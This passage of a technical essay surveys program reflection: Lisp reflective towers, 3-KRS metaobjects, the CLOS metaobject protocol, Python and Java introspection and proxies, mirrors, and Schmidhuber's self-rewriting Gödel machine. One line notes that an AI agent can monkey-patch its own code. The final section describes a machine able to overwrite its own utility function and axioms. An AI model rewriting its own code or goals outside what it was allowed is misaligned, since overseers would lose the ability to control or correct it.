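The tower also keeps work that a single-level model would discard. In an example that Wand and Friedman credit to des Rivières, `k` is the continuation that returns to the prompt at level 0, and the program evaluates `(cons (k '2) (k '3))`, where `cons` makes a pair from two values. The first call to `k` prints 2 and returns to the prompt. With only one level, the program would never make the pair. In Brown, the unfinished `cons` remains one level up. If the user exits with the word foo, foo becomes the first half of the pair, and the second call to `k` prints 3. If the user then exits with bar, bar becomes the second half and the system prints `(foo . bar)`.

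Brown programs have less access to their interpreter than 3-Lisp programs do. A 3-Lisp program can recover essentially the whole text of its interpreter, so even renaming a variable in the interpreter produces, strictly speaking, a different language. Brown programs can obtain the expression, environment and continuation, but not the interpreter's text or the metacontinuation. This is enough to define `if`, assignment and even `lambda`, the construct that creates new procedures, so a reflective system can be useful without giving its programs full access to the interpreter. The language used to implement a reflective system also need not be reflective.

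### Why a declarative self-model costs more

In 3-Lisp, one representation both describes the system and runs it, which Maes calls *procedural reflection*. `boundp-else-bind-to-one` works on the same environment that the interpreter was using and will continue to use, so the causal connection needs no extra mechanism.

That holds for the tower as Smith defined it, but on a real machine G does most of the processing, and the interpreter text that a program can inspect is often not what is running. Maes notes that someone has to guarantee that G behaves exactly as the inspectable interpreter would. The connection therefore takes no extra work from the language's designer, but its implementer has to write code that constructs the right state on the way up the tower and absorbs it correctly on the way down.

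Declarative reflection is a problem even for the designer, because a statement such as "the cache must fit in 50 megabytes" doesn't run anything by itself.

Smith gives an example from automated reasoning. Suppose a theorem prover should follow the rule "if you cannot prove that p is false, assume p". We could express the rule as a logical sentence about which sentences follow from which others, and add it to the prover's premises. The prover could then draw conclusions about a reasoner that follows the rule, but would not itself follow the rule, because its representation would lack the downward link.

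Maes places FOL, Richard Weyhrauch's logic-based reasoning system, between the two extremes. FOL uses one technique to keep its self-representation accurate and another to make that representation affect the system. She writes that proving the two techniques together keep the system and its representation consistent is far less trivial than in the procedural case.

Procedural reflection is limited in that 3-Lisp cannot express statements. Smith observes that a program can set x to 3 or test whether x is 3, but cannot state that x is 3. He therefore did not regard 3-Lisp as fully reflective, even by the definition he used at the time.

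### Only what the self-representation has terms for

A reflective system could always use a different theory of itself, and the choice of theory decides what a program can do to itself. Smith called this the *theory relativity* of reflection. He points out that environments do not exist as objects in an ordinary Lisp. They belong to one way of explaining how Lisp works, and the lambda calculus, a mathematical theory of functions, does not use them. But once a language gives programs access to environments, programs can inspect and change them.

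Maes demonstrates this with three interpreters for Lisp. The first is a single call, `(eval expr env cont)`, with terms for the interpreter as a whole, the program, the environment and the continuation. A program with this self-representation could run extra code before and after every evaluation, for example to keep a log, but it could not change how the interpreter treats one particular kind of expression, because the representation has no terms for the steps inside `eval`.

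The second interpreter spells out those steps, with separate cases for numbers, symbols, quotations, built-in procedures and user-defined procedures. This allows a program to change the rule for what a name means inside a procedure. Suppose `scale` multiplies its input by `rate`, and a program calls `(scale 5)` where `rate` is 3. In Maes's original version, the body of `scale` can use only the procedure's own inputs, so `rate` has no value there. Her variant replaces one function in the interpreter so that the body can also use names defined at the point of the call, and the result is 15.

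A program could not make that change with the first interpreter. The second interpreter, however, has no term for the continuation, because it relies on the ordinary nesting of procedure calls to keep track of unfinished work. A program with this self-representation could change the rules for names but could not define `catch` by saving a continuation and calling it later.

Her third interpreter describes everything in terms of machine operations, such as saving and restoring registers and jumping to another instruction. It suits a program that needs to analyse or reduce its own use of time and memory, but the recursive structure that is explicit in the second interpreter is only implicit in the third. More detail therefore does not simply mean more reflective power, and none of the three interpreters can replace the other two.

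3-Lisp has similar gaps. Des Rivières lists several things its interpreter leaves out, including error handling, input and output, and garbage collection, which frees memory a program no longer needs. Climbing to a higher level doesn't help, because the interpreter there has the same code and so omits the same things. Someone would have to write an interpreter that represents garbage collection before a 3-Lisp program could use reflection to change its own.

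## Metaobjects in 3-KRS and the Common Lisp Object System

3-Lisp keeps the rules of the language in one interpreter. In an object-oriented language, the designer can instead split the interpreter into pieces and attach each piece to the part of the program it governs.

An *object* groups data with the procedures that work on it. The data is stored in named *slots*, and the procedures are called *methods*. A program uses an object by sending it a *message*, which names the method to run. A *class* defines the slots and methods for all objects of one kind, which are called its *instances*. A class can also inherit slots and methods from a more general class. For example, the class `Person` might have a slot for the year of birth and a method `age`. If John is an instance of `Person`, sending John the message `age` runs that method on his year of birth.

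### Smalltalk's classes are objects too

In Smalltalk, a class is itself an object, and a program can send it messages while it runs. In Pharo, a modern version of Smalltalk that Nierstrasz describes, the metaobjects include classes, compiled methods, the call stack and running processes. (A metaobject is an object that describes or controls how another object is implemented or interpreted.)

A program can ask `Person` for a list of its methods, which is introspection. It can also give the class a new method:

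```
Person compile: 'isAdult ^ self age >= 18'
```

The object John existed before this line ran, but it can now respond to `isAdult` because Smalltalk looks for the method in John's class when the message arrives.

Adding a method is *structural reflection*, which works on a program's classes and methods. *Behavioural reflection* works on the program's execution. For example, a program might change what happens whenever an object receives a message, or use the call stack to make a procedure return to a different caller. The program's classes and methods would still look the same in an editor.

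A programmer who wants to log every use of `age` could either make a structural change, replacing `age` with a version that prints a line first, or a behavioural one, keeping `age` as it is and changing how the system carries out messages. Glamorous Toolkit's *What is Intercession?* lists logging, profiling and debugging among the main uses of intercession.

Maes had two complaints about the object-oriented languages of the 1980s. The first was that they supported only a fixed set of reflective facilities. An object could have its own printing method because the language's designers had provided for one. If a programmer also wanted objects to have their own editing methods, someone had to change the interpreter to use them.

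The second was that a class mixed information about its subject with information about itself. A `Person` class might contain one method for calculating a person's age and another for printing a `Person` object. An `Author` slot in an object representing a book could name the book's writer or the programmer who created the object. Later versions of Smalltalk gave each class a *metaclass* to describe it, but ordinary classes still mixed the two kinds of information. Maes cited a study by Alan Borning and Tim O'Shea in which metaclasses often confused Smalltalk users, and suggested that this mixing might be the reason. Bracha (2010), in *through looking glass darkly*, made a similar complaint about Smalltalk and the Common Lisp Object System, and preferred to put reflection in separate objects called mirrors.

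### A metaobject for every object

Maes's own language, 3-KRS, gives every object a separate metaobject, and the two are linked to each other. The object John contains only information about John the person. His metaobject contains methods for printing the object, making new instances from it and finding the information it inherits. It also records who created the object and when, so the two meanings of `Author` are kept in separate objects.

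This separation of levels is the first of five properties that Maes wanted in an object-oriented reflective language. According to her, no earlier language had all five.

The second is uniformity. Everything in 3-KRS is an object, including classes, slots, methods, messages and the metaobjects themselves, so a program can reflect on any of them.

The third is completeness. Maes divided the interpreter's code into blocks, each covering one aspect of how one type of object works, and put the blocks into the slots of a set of standard metaobjects that together represent the whole interpreter. The standard metaobject for a message, for instance, has slots for the method that evaluates the message and for the environment and continuation of that evaluation. A reflective procedure in 3-Lisp also receives an environment and a continuation, as inputs.

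The fourth property is consistency, meaning that the system actually uses its self-representation to run. When 3-KRS prints John, it uses the printing method in his metaobject. The fifth is that a program can modify metaobjects while it runs, which changes its behaviour. These two properties give 3-KRS its causal connection.

Because each object has its own metaobject, a programmer can change the language for one object only. In 3-KRS, an object normally inherits from a single source. In Maes's example, the object Mickey Mouse needs to inherit from both `Mouse` and `Human`, so the programmer gives it a metaobject whose inheritance method searches both. John, an ordinary human, still inherits in the usual way. To make the change for all persons, the programmer attaches the special metaobject to `Person`, because an object that isn't given its own metaobject gets a copy of its class's.

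### Tracing a message without editing it

Suppose a programmer wants to know when a program evaluates one particular message. She could add print statements and delete them later, but Maes pointed out that deleting them often introduces new errors. In 3-KRS the message is an object with a metaobject, which we can call M, and the programmer can do the following:

1. She creates a tracing metaobject, T. It inherits everything from M except the evaluation method. T's version prints a line, runs M's evaluation method, and prints another line.
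2. She changes the message's metaobject link so that it points to T instead of M.
3. When the program reaches the message, the interpreter runs T's evaluation method. The program gets the same result as before, and the programmer sees the two printed lines.
4. When she has finished, she points the link back to M.

The message and the method it names stay the same throughout. T doesn't depend on what the message does, so she can attach the same kind of tracer to any other message. 3-KRS came with a library of such metaobjects, including ones for tracing and for printing objects neatly.

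Tracing is meant only to observe the program, but attaching T is intercession because it changes how the interpreter carries out the message. T could also bypass M's evaluation method and return 30 for every request for someone's age.

### The second interpreter

Since metaobjects are objects, each needs its own metaobject, and so on without end. 3-KRS creates a metaobject only when something needs it, so the endless chain doesn't fill its memory.

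A second problem still arises when the program runs. T's evaluation method is itself a 3-KRS program made of messages. To evaluate those messages, the interpreter would have to run their metaobjects' evaluation methods, which consist of more messages.

Maes stopped this regress with a second, implicit interpreter. Before every operation on an object, this interpreter checks whether the object's metaobject specifies a nonstandard method. If so, it runs that method; otherwise it performs the operation directly, which is meant to give the same result as the standard method. In the tracing example, the interpreter finds T's special evaluation method and runs it. The messages inside that method have standard metaobjects, so the interpreter evaluates them directly.

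Consistency is therefore weaker than it first appears. In the standard case, 3-KRS, like 3-Lisp, runs different code from the code a program can inspect, and the implementer has to ensure that the two agree. The check for a special method is also part of the fixed core, since it has to happen before any metaobject can have an effect.

### Reporting and overriding in the Common Lisp Object System

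The Common Lisp Object System (CLOS) is part of the official Common Lisp standard. Kiczales, des Rivières and Bobrow described CLOS as a program written in CLOS, which other programmers could extend, in *The CLOS Metaobject Protocol*. A *metaobject protocol* is a set of documented calls through which programs can examine and customise metaobjects. The CLOS protocol never became part of the standard, but LispWorks' *The Common Lisp Object System MetaObject Protocol* calls it a de facto standard.

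CLOS has metaobjects for the elements of a program, such as classes, slot definitions and methods. An ordinary object like John does not have its own metaobject in CLOS, though it would in 3-KRS. John's class controls how the object works. That class is also an object, and its own class, the metaclass, controls how CLOS stores John's slots.

Methods in CLOS belong to *generic functions*. A generic function is a procedure with several methods, and CLOS chooses among them based on the classes of the inputs. To override part of CLOS, a programmer defines a new metaclass and adds a method for it to one of the protocol's generic functions.

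Some functions in the protocol only return information. `class-of` returns an object's class, and `class-slots` returns the slots that instances of a class have. `class-precedence-list` returns a class and its ancestors in order of priority for inheritance. According to LispWorks' *Generic Functions and Methods Dictionary*, which reproduces the specification, the results are undefined if a program alters the lists that these functions return. A program therefore cannot rely on editing these lists to change a class.

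A programmer changes the order of inheritance by overriding `compute-class-precedence-list`, which CLOS calls to work out the order. CLOS stores the result, and `class-precedence-list` returns it. Reading and controlling the order therefore use separate functions, whereas the cache program used its settings record for both.

However, the downward link can lag. CLOS works out the order when it *finalizes* a class (prepares it to have instances). According to LispWorks' *Concepts*, this happens by the time the program creates the first instance, and again if someone redefines the class. If a programmer adds an override after finalization, it should not affect the stored order until CLOS finalizes the class again.

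Such an override can help move old programs to CLOS. *Metaobject protocols* (Kiczales, Ashley and colleagues, 1993) discusses programs written for Flavors and Loops, two earlier Lisp object systems. Both systems also let a class inherit from several others, but they order its ancestors differently from CLOS. If a programmer translated only the syntax, an object might inherit the wrong method. The override lets the translated classes keep the old order.

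### An override in code

Another of their examples concerns memory. A graphics program has a class `position` with two slots, `x` and `y`, and creates many instances that use both. Storing each instance as a small array is compact and fast. A second program has a class `person` with a thousand slots, one for each property that might be known about someone, and each instance uses only a few of them. An array would waste most of its space, whereas a hash table, which stores only the slots in use, would be slower to read but much smaller.

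CLOS implementations typically store an instance's slots in an array. The following code makes `person` use hash tables instead. It is based on an example by Kiczales and colleagues, which uses simpler names than the real protocol and only outlines the methods, so the method bodies here are illustrative.

```
(defclass hash-table-class (standard-class) ())

(defmethod allocate-instance ((c hash-table-class))
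  (make-hash-table))

(defmethod get-value ((c hash-table-class) instance slot-name)
  (gethash slot-name instance))

(defmethod set-value ((c hash-table-class) instance slot-name new-value)
  (setf (gethash slot-name instance) new-value))

(defclass person ()
  (name age address ...)
  (:metaclass hash-table-class))
```

The first definition creates a new kind of class, which inherits everything from the standard kind. The next three replace the standard ways of creating an instance, reading a slot and setting a slot. The last defines `person` and uses the `:metaclass` option to make it a class of the new kind.

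When the program creates a person, CLOS calls `allocate-instance` on the class `person`. Because `person` is an instance of `hash-table-class`, the new method runs and returns an empty table instead of space for a thousand slots. Setting the person's age to 27 calls `set-value`, which adds one entry, and reading the age calls `get-value`, which returns 27. A real implementation would also have to record each instance's class. The class `position` doesn't have the `:metaclass` option, so its instances remain arrays.

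This override changes how CLOS stores the objects that represent people without changing the program's results. The rest of the code can stay the same.

### Why CLOS opens only selected parts

Kiczales and colleagues argued that high-level languages are useful because they hide implementation details, but that this can also make programs slow, since programmers can't adjust what is hidden. They therefore exposed only the essential structure of the implementation. They chose what to expose based largely on users' complaints, such as those about the memory problem with `person`, and refined a prototype over five years with feedback from a large community.

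The designers of the CLOS metaobject protocol found it difficult to decide what to expose. In *A Review of The Art of the Metaobject Protocol*, Gabriel (2010) recalls that they at first described the obvious points of customisation in their own implementation, but this restricted other implementations too much. He adds that programmers can't change everything because, if CLOS runs on CLOS, changing it too much may stop it from working or leave them unable to understand what it is doing.

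The main benefit of opening only selected parts is speed. Reading a slot should take about two memory reads, and calling a customisable generic function every time would take far longer. Gabriel notes that implementations therefore almost never call `slot-value-using-class`, the real protocol's equivalent of `get-value`, unless a programmer has overridden it. Skipping the call is safe only if overriding particular generic functions is the sole way to customise slot access. The implicit interpreter in 3-KRS uses a similar shortcut, although Maes describes it as making its check before every operation.

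When a program calls a generic function, CLOS finds the classes of the inputs, lists the methods that apply to them, combines these into a single procedure, and runs it. Programmers can override the listing and combining steps. To save time, CLOS keeps the combined procedure and reuses it when the function is called again with inputs of the same classes. Kiczales and colleagues write that the protocol adds no overhead after that first call.

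Saving results also limits the programmer, because it works only if an override always gives the same result for the same inputs. A program can't use an override to choose different methods when memory is short. Similarly, the rule for the order of inheritance may depend only on which classes each class directly inherits from, and in what order.

The larger limitation is that the CLOS protocol doesn't cover how Lisp binds variables or calls ordinary functions, so it has no equivalent of the environment and continuation that 3-Lisp passes to `boundp-else-bind-to-one`. Kiczales and colleagues explored some of these areas with separate protocols for Scheme. One of them, Ploy, has nine generic functions. With it they could change the order in which Scheme evaluates a procedure's arguments, or print a message whenever a program uses a particular variable. Each extension took between 8 and 30 lines.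 The extensions are written in CLOS while the programs they affect are in Scheme, so there is no reflective tower, and customising Scheme this way doesn't in itself let Scheme programs modify themselves.

### When the program text is no longer a guide

In her later article, Maes devoted a section to the dangers of reflection. A system that can modify itself takes over some control from its programmer. What one level of the system does depends on its own code and on the code of every reflective level above it, so the system may become extremely difficult to program. Reflection also makes the system's rules more explicit to the system but less clear to people, which is why she worried about relying on the source code.

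3-KRS makes this problem worse in one respect. In 3-Lisp, reflection happens only where the program calls a reflective procedure, which Maes calls *explicit reflection*. 3-KRS also has *implicit reflection*, in which the interpreter automatically uses a special metaobject. While T is attached to a message, nothing in the message shows that evaluating it will also run T's code.

Maes wanted a discipline for using reflection, though she said nobody yet knew what it should be. She expected researchers to design safer and weaker versions of reflection.

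The CLOS protocol is one such weaker version, although its designers restricted it mainly for speed and clean design. They wanted programmers to be able to mark in the source code where they had changed the language, and to change one feature without taking over others. A reader of the definition of `person` can see the `:metaclass` option and look up the four definitions behind it. The definition of `position` has no such option, so she can rule out `hash-table-class` as the cause of a fault there.

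This limits where damage can occur but not how severe it can be, because an override can contain any Lisp code. Under the specification, the results of breaking many restrictions are undefined, so an implementation doesn't have to detect violations. If `get-value` returned 30 for every person's age, it would break the rule that reading a slot returns the slot's contents, but the program could still run without an error message.

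## Reading and changing a running program in Python and Java

Most programmers now encounter these abilities in the standard libraries of ordinary languages, where functions in the same module can provide different capabilities. The documentation for Python's `inspect` module describes the whole module as a way to get information about "live objects", but one of its best-known functions, `getsource`, reads source code from a file on disk.

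### Three operations on one Python function

Suppose the cache program loads a file, `cache.py`, that contains the single line `def limit(): return 400`. While the program is running, a programmer edits the file so that the line returns 500. The program then does the following, with the results shown on the right:

```
inspect.getsource(cache.limit)           # 'def limit(): return 500\n'
400 in cache.limit.__code__.co_consts    # True
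cache.limit()                            # 400
```

`getsource` returns the edited text. It gets the text through Python's *linecache* module, which fetches lines from a source file and caches them. According to gopy's *Lib/linecache.py*, a set of notes on Python's implementation, the cache also records each file's size and modification time, so Python can tell when a file has changed. The running function still returns 400 because Python compiled the old line when it loaded the file, so for the running program the file is only a self-description.

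Python's `inspect.getsource` can return the wrong piece of text if someone edits the source file while the program is running. A compiled function records the number of its first line in the file, and that number doesn't change when someone inserts ten lines above the function.

The expression with `__code__` reads the function's *code object*, the compiled form that Python executes. This is introspection. A program can also put a different code object in its place:

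```
old = cache.limit.__code__
cache.limit.__code__ = old.replace(
    co_consts=tuple(600 if c == 400 else c for c in old.co_consts))
cache.limit()                            # 600
```

A code object can't be edited, so `replace` makes a copy with a different constant, and assigning the copy to `__code__` puts it into use. The `__code__` attribute passes both tests for causal connection, though trivially, because Python runs the same code object that the program reads there. `getsource` still returns source text containing 500.

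A program can also change its behaviour without reading anything first, by assigning a new method to a class:

```
class Cache:
    def limit(self): return 400

c = Cache()
Cache.limit = lambda self: 700
c.limit()                                # 700
```

As in Smalltalk, the new method also applies to objects that already exist, such as `c`. This is a form of intercession that programmers call monkey-patching. An AI agent can patch its own Python code with the same kind of assignment. But if the program had stored `c.limit` under another name beforehand, calling that name would still run the old method. Python also rejects such assignments on built-in types like `int`.

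Like the slots in Maes's frame for John's salary, the attributes of a Python function differ in whether changing them affects what the function does. Changing `__doc__`, the documentation text, has no effect, but changing `__defaults__`, which holds the values used for missing arguments, affects the next call.

Some of the reading functions can also return wrong information. `inspect.signature` reports which arguments a function accepts, but according to Python's documentation, the standard implementation may use the function's `__signature__` attribute if it has one. If a programmer sets that attribute to a signature with no parameters, `inspect.signature` can report that a function takes no arguments even though it requires one. The result doesn't show whether it came from the attribute or the function's code.

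Reading can also have side effects. Python's `getmembers` lists an object's attributes with their values, and some attributes may be procedures that compute a value on request. `getmembers` runs these procedures, so listing an object's contents could open a network connection or advance a counter. Von Neumann had a similar worry when he considered having a machine examine its own working parts. Python 3.11 added `getmembers_static`, which avoids running these procedures but can miss attributes created dynamically.

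### Connecting a frame to its variables in Python 3.13

Python keeps a *frame* for each procedure call in progress. Like the object behind Smalltalk's `thisContext`, it links to the caller's frame. Its `f_locals` attribute maps the names of the call's local variables to their values. Until recently, writing to that mapping inside a function did not change the variables.

Shannon and Gao (2021), in *PEP 667*, a Python Enhancement Proposal, give this example:

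```
def f():
    x = 1
    sys._getframe().f_locals['x'] = 2
    print(x)
```

Python 3.12 prints 1. For speed, it keeps a function's variables in an array, and reading `f_locals` builds a dictionary from that array. The assignment changes the dictionary but not the array. In a class body, the same assignment works because the mapping is where the variables are stored.

Debuggers could call an internal function that copied the dictionary back into the array, but this could overwrite newer values with outdated ones. Suppose x and y are both 1 when the debugger gets its dictionary, and the program then sets y to 2. If the debugger sets x to 5 in the dictionary and copies everything back, y returns to 1 because the dictionary still holds its old value.

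Python 3.13 implements the proposal and prints 2. Inside a function, `f_locals` used to be a copy of the variables. It is now a view that reads from and writes to the variables themselves. A change to either immediately appears in the other, so the two are causally connected in both directions.

Another of their examples, shortened here, comes close to the test for Maes's `boundp-else-bind-to-one`, which gives a value to a variable that has none:

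```
def caller_locals():
    return sys._getframe(1).f_locals

def test():
    if 0: y = 1              # makes y a local variable but never runs
    caller_locals()['y'] = 4
    print(y)
```

In Python 3.12 the program stops with an error at the last line, because y still has no value. In 3.13 it prints 4.

A program can use the view to change the values of local variables, but not to create or remove them. It can set a local variable to `None`, but trying to delete it raises an error. It can add a new name, z, to the view, but code in the function that uses z still fails. A Smalltalk program can also redirect a procedure's result to a different caller, which a Python program can't do because the frame's link to its caller is read-only.

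Unlike `f_locals`, the built-in function `locals()` still returns an ordinary dictionary inside a function. Since Python 3.13, each call makes a new, independent snapshot, so `locals()['x'] = 2` leaves `x` unchanged. At the top level of a module or in a class body, `locals()` returns the actual namespace, and the same assignment changes `x`.

Shannon and Gao considered making `locals()` a write-through view too. They chose snapshots because the rule was the easiest to explain and remember, and because a reader can then tell from the code whether the programmer wanted write access. The change broke some programs. For example, `exec` runs a string as code, and a function could previously call `exec('a = 0')` and then `exec('print(a)')` because both calls used the same hidden dictionary. Now each call gets its own snapshot, so the second fails unless the programmer passes the same namespace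 to both.

### What Java's reflection library can change

Java's reflection library lets a program ask an object for its class, and ask the class for its superclass, fields, methods and constructors. It can also call methods and set fields that it finds by name. If the cache program were a Java object `c` with a private field `limit`, it could do this:

```
Field f = Cache.class.getDeclaredField("limit");
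f.setAccessible(true);
f.getInt(c);          // 250
f.setInt(c, 400);     // the cache can now hold 400 entries
```

The library cannot add a method to `Cache`, remove one, or replace a method's code, so Bracha and Ungar (2004), in *Mirrors*, rated it as supporting introspection only. They distinguished *self-modification*, in which a program changes its own structure, from *intercession*, in which it changes the semantics of its language from within. They treated running code generated during execution as a special case of self-modification.

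| System | Introspection | Self-modification | Intercession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java reflection library | Yes | No | No |
| Java Debug Interface | Yes | Limited | No |
| Strongtalk, a Smalltalk dialect | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smalltalk | Yes | Yes | Very limited |
| Self, a language without classes | Yes | Yes | Very limited |
| CLOS | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the terms used for the cache program, the last two columns of the table are both intercession. Setting `limit` to 400 is also intercession, but the table doesn't count it for Java because it changes a value, not the program's structure.

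The library also represents a program differently from how the programmer wrote it. Bracha and Ungar point out that the Java compiler adds extra classes and methods to implement some features, such as classes nested inside other classes. When a program lists a class's methods, the list includes those the compiler added. The library doesn't represent the individual statements inside a method, so a program can find out that a method uses `limit` only by other means, such as reading the compiled file.

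### Proxies in Java and JavaScript

Java can also change what happens when a program calls a method, but this requires a substitute object. A *dynamic proxy* is an object that passes every call it receives to a handler written by the programmer. Suppose the cache program gets prices from an object through the interface `PriceSource`, which lists methods without their code. The programmer can create a proxy for `PriceSource` whose handler prints a line, calls the real object and returns its answer. The rest of the program then uses the proxy as it would use the real object.

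Van Cutsem and Miller (2010), in *Proxies*, count Java's proxies as intercession. They use the same three categories as Bracha and Ungar, and credit the division to Kiczales and colleagues. Introspection is read-only access to an object's structure, self-modification changes that structure, and intercession redefines the semantics of operations on specific objects. The two papers differ on Java. Bracha and Ungar give its reflection library a plain "no" for intercession, although proxies were already available in the same package.

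Java's proxies intercept only method calls, and they can stand in only for interfaces. If the program had declared its price source with a class, a proxy couldn't have replaced it. A proxy also doesn't affect code that already has the real object. In 3-KRS, by contrast, the programmer attached her tracer to the existing message, so the program couldn't bypass it.

Van Cutsem and Miller designed a broader version for JavaScript. JavaScript programs could already list an object's properties and add or delete them, but had no standard way to change what reading a property did. In their design, a handler can intercept 12 operations, including reading, setting and deleting a property.

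The designers of JavaScript proxies deliberately did not let handlers intercept the test for whether two references point to the same object. Programmers assume that this test always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and a handler could have broken that assumption. The designers also preserved JavaScript's guarantee that nobody can change a frozen object. A handler may reject a request to freeze its proxy. If it accepts, it must supply a fixed set of properties, and the system bypasses the handler from then on.

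This adds almost no overhead to ordinary objects. In an unoptimised prototype, reading a property took 0.39 microseconds on an ordinary object and 0.73 through a proxy. A later paper, *On the design of the ECMAScript Reflection API* (Van Cutsem and Miller, 2012), describes proxies as the most prominent part of the reflection facilities in the then upcoming JavaScript standard.

A proxy can provide access that the owner can later revoke. For example, Alice gives Bob a proxy for a valuable object, Carol, and keeps a switch. After she turns it off, the handler raises an error whenever Bob tries to use the proxy. But if one of Carol's methods returns Carol, Bob receives the real object and no longer needs the proxy. Van Cutsem and Miller prevent this with a *membrane*, which wraps every object that passes through it in either direction and uses one switch for all of them.

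### Replacing Java classes, and limits on access

A Java program needs an *agent*, a component to which the Java runtime gives special access, to change the code of a class already loaded. An agent can supply a new version of the class with different code inside its methods, but the standard facility doesn't let it add or remove fields or methods, or change which class the new version inherits from. Calls already in progress finish with the old code, while later ones use the new code. An agent could make the existing `limit` method return 700, but it couldn't give existing `Person` objects a new `isAdult` method, which took one line in Smalltalk.

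Recent versions of Java have narrowed what a program can do to itself by default. Since Java 17, released in 2021, reflection can't reach private members of Java's own library unless whoever starts the program grants access. Since Java 21, the runtime prints a warning when an agent is loaded into a running program.

Java has also begun to restrict changes to *final* fields, which are supposed to keep their first value. For years reflection could overwrite many of them, sometimes with odd results:

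```
class Cache {
    private final int limit = 250;
    boolean isFull(int n) { return n >= limit; }
}
```

Because `limit` is a constant with the value 250, the compiler puts that number directly into `isFull`. A program can then use reflection to set the field to 400 and read back 400, but `isFull` still uses 250. Only the downward test, which checks whether changing the field changes what `isFull` does, shows that the change hasn't worked.

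Java 26, released in March 2026, prints a warning by default when a program changes a final field through reflection. Its developers plan to turn the warning into an error in a later version, though whoever starts the program will still be able to allow such changes. If final fields cannot be changed, the runtime can treat them as constants and run faster. The CLOS designers accepted limits on overriding for a similar reason.

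### Reflection before the program runs in C++26

C++26, the 2026 edition of the C++ standard, allows reflection only during compilation. The expression `^^Cache` produces a value that represents the class `Cache`. Code that runs inside the compiler can use this value to look up the class's fields and generate, for example, a procedure that prints each field by name. If a programmer adds a field and recompiles, the new procedure prints that field too.

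The representation no longer exists when the program runs, so the program can't use `^^Cache` to discover or change anything about its current state. The printing procedure contains the field names as constants, as a quine contains its template. These names normally stay accurate because C++ has no standard way to alter a class in a running program.

Bracha and Ungar describe earlier systems in which code could influence how the compiler translated it, which they considered a form of intercession. C++26 is more limited. A program can generate new code and classes from the information it reads, but it can't redefine an existing class or change what an operation means.

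### Mirrors

In Java and Smalltalk, any code that has an object can ask for its class and start reflecting from there. Bracha and Ungar argued for moving reflection out of ordinary objects and into separate ones called *mirrors*. Their example looks up the class of a car. In the usual design, a program asks the car:

```
myCar.getClass()
```

With mirrors, it first has to ask a separate facility for a mirror on the car:

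```
Reflection.reflect(myCar).getClass()
```

The code changes little, but the car object no longer has any reflective methods. A program that can't access `Reflection` can't make a mirror, so whoever sets up the program can withhold reflection from it. They could also supply mirrors that show an object's structure without allowing changes.

Bracha and Ungar were mainly concerned with the more practical benefits of mirrors. Removing reflection from a finished Smalltalk program is difficult because the class objects that every program needs also contain the methods for adding new code. With mirrors, a developer can check whether the program ever refers to the reflection facility and, if not, leave it out to save space on a small device. With suitable mirrors, the same browsing tool can also work on a program in another process. Ungar used this to debug Klein, a virtual machine with no reflective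 facilities of its own, from a separate system over a network.

They also wanted separate mirrors for a program's *code*, the text or compiled description, and its *computation*, the running process. A tool that displays classes could then read them from a database of source code, where operations such as calling a method make no sense. Python's `inspect` module doesn't separate the two, so `getsource` can return source text that says `return 500` for a function that returns 400 when called.

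Mirrors can also make self-modification safer. Strongtalk, the Smalltalk dialect in the table, lets a programmer prepare changes on a copy of the code while the program keeps running the original. The system then installs all the changes in one step. If a program instead renamed a method and then updated the code that calls it, a call to the old name between the two changes would fail.

The separation is sometimes awkward. A list might print itself as "A List containing (a Car, a Truck)". The printing code needs a mirror to get the class name, "List", but gets the contents from the list's ordinary methods, so it has to switch between the two levels to produce one line of text.

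Withholding mirrors improves security only if programs have no other way to get the same information or power. A program that gets an unrestricted mirror can read private data and use any object it can reach, including objects that hold permissions the program was never given. Designers would have to decide which objects each mirror may show and which changes it may make. By 2010, nobody had demonstrated a working mirror system that did this for security.

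## The Gödel machine and the question of what must stay fixed

Python, Java and CLOS let a program change itself, but the programmer decides whether a change is worth making. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a machine that makes this decision itself, changing its own code only after it has proved that the change will increase its expected success. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 work on the limits of proof used formulas that refer to themselves.

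Schmidhuber also claims that the Gödel machine has no unmodifiable software. Maes, by contrast, thought that any reflective system must have a kernel it cannot modify, and two papers from 2026 argue for something similar.

### What the machine contains

The Gödel machine runs in discrete time steps. Its state, s, is a string of bits that includes a clock, the latest input from the environment, the current output and the software, p. At first p has two parts that share the processor's time. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a learning algorithm that steers a robot. The other is a *proof searcher*.

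The designer supplies a utility function u. In the typical case, it is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time T:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each step, and E is the expected value.

The proof searcher works from axioms stored in p. They describe:

- how each hardware instruction changes the state
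- which events bring rewards, and what computation costs
- what the designer knows about the environment
- the standard rules of arithmetic, probability and text handling
- what the memory contained at the start, including p
- the utility function

For example, one of Schmidhuber's hardware axioms states that the number marking the next instruction goes up by 1 at every step unless a certain bit signals a jump.

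As in a quine, p can contain a description of p without circularity. The axioms are therefore a complete self-description of the machine at the moment it starts.

### Six instructions for writing proofs

The searcher tries out many small programs called *proof techniques*, each of which builds a proof line by line. A proof technique can read any part of the state, but it can work on the proof only through six instructions:

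1. `get-axiom(n)` adds the nth axiom to the proof.
2. `apply-rule(k, m, n)` applies inference rule k to lines m and n and adds the result. If the rule doesn't fit those lines, the machine interrupts the technique.
3. `delete-theorem(m)` removes a line to free memory.
4. `set-switchprog(m, n)` copies a program from the technique's scratch memory into a variable called `switchprog`. This program is the proposed rewrite.
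5. `check()` tests whether the last line proves that running `switchprog` is worthwhile. If so, it runs it.
6. `state2theorem(m, n)` reads bits m to n of the current state and adds what it finds as a theorem.

A technique can add only lines that follow from the axioms and observations, so the machine doesn't need a separate step to verify the proof.

The `state2theorem` instruction performs introspection. If a proof technique calls it at step 7,770,000 to read bits 6 to 9, the instruction might add the theorem that these bits were 1001 at step 7,775,555. The preliminary checks and reading the clock take the 5,555 steps in between. Because the theorem includes the time, it can't become outdated, unlike the cache program's manual.

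Reading some bits changes them. For instance, the number marking the next instruction changes with every step of the reading procedure. `state2theorem` first checks whether reading would disturb the bits, and does nothing if it would. The machine can sometimes work out the values of such bits by analysing the code that is running, but some values may remain unknowable. Schmidhuber compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

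`set-switchprog` only prepares the intercession, and `check()` starts it. Once `switchprog` has control, it can overwrite any part of the state except the parts that only the hardware can write, such as the clock. It can replace the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms or the utility function.

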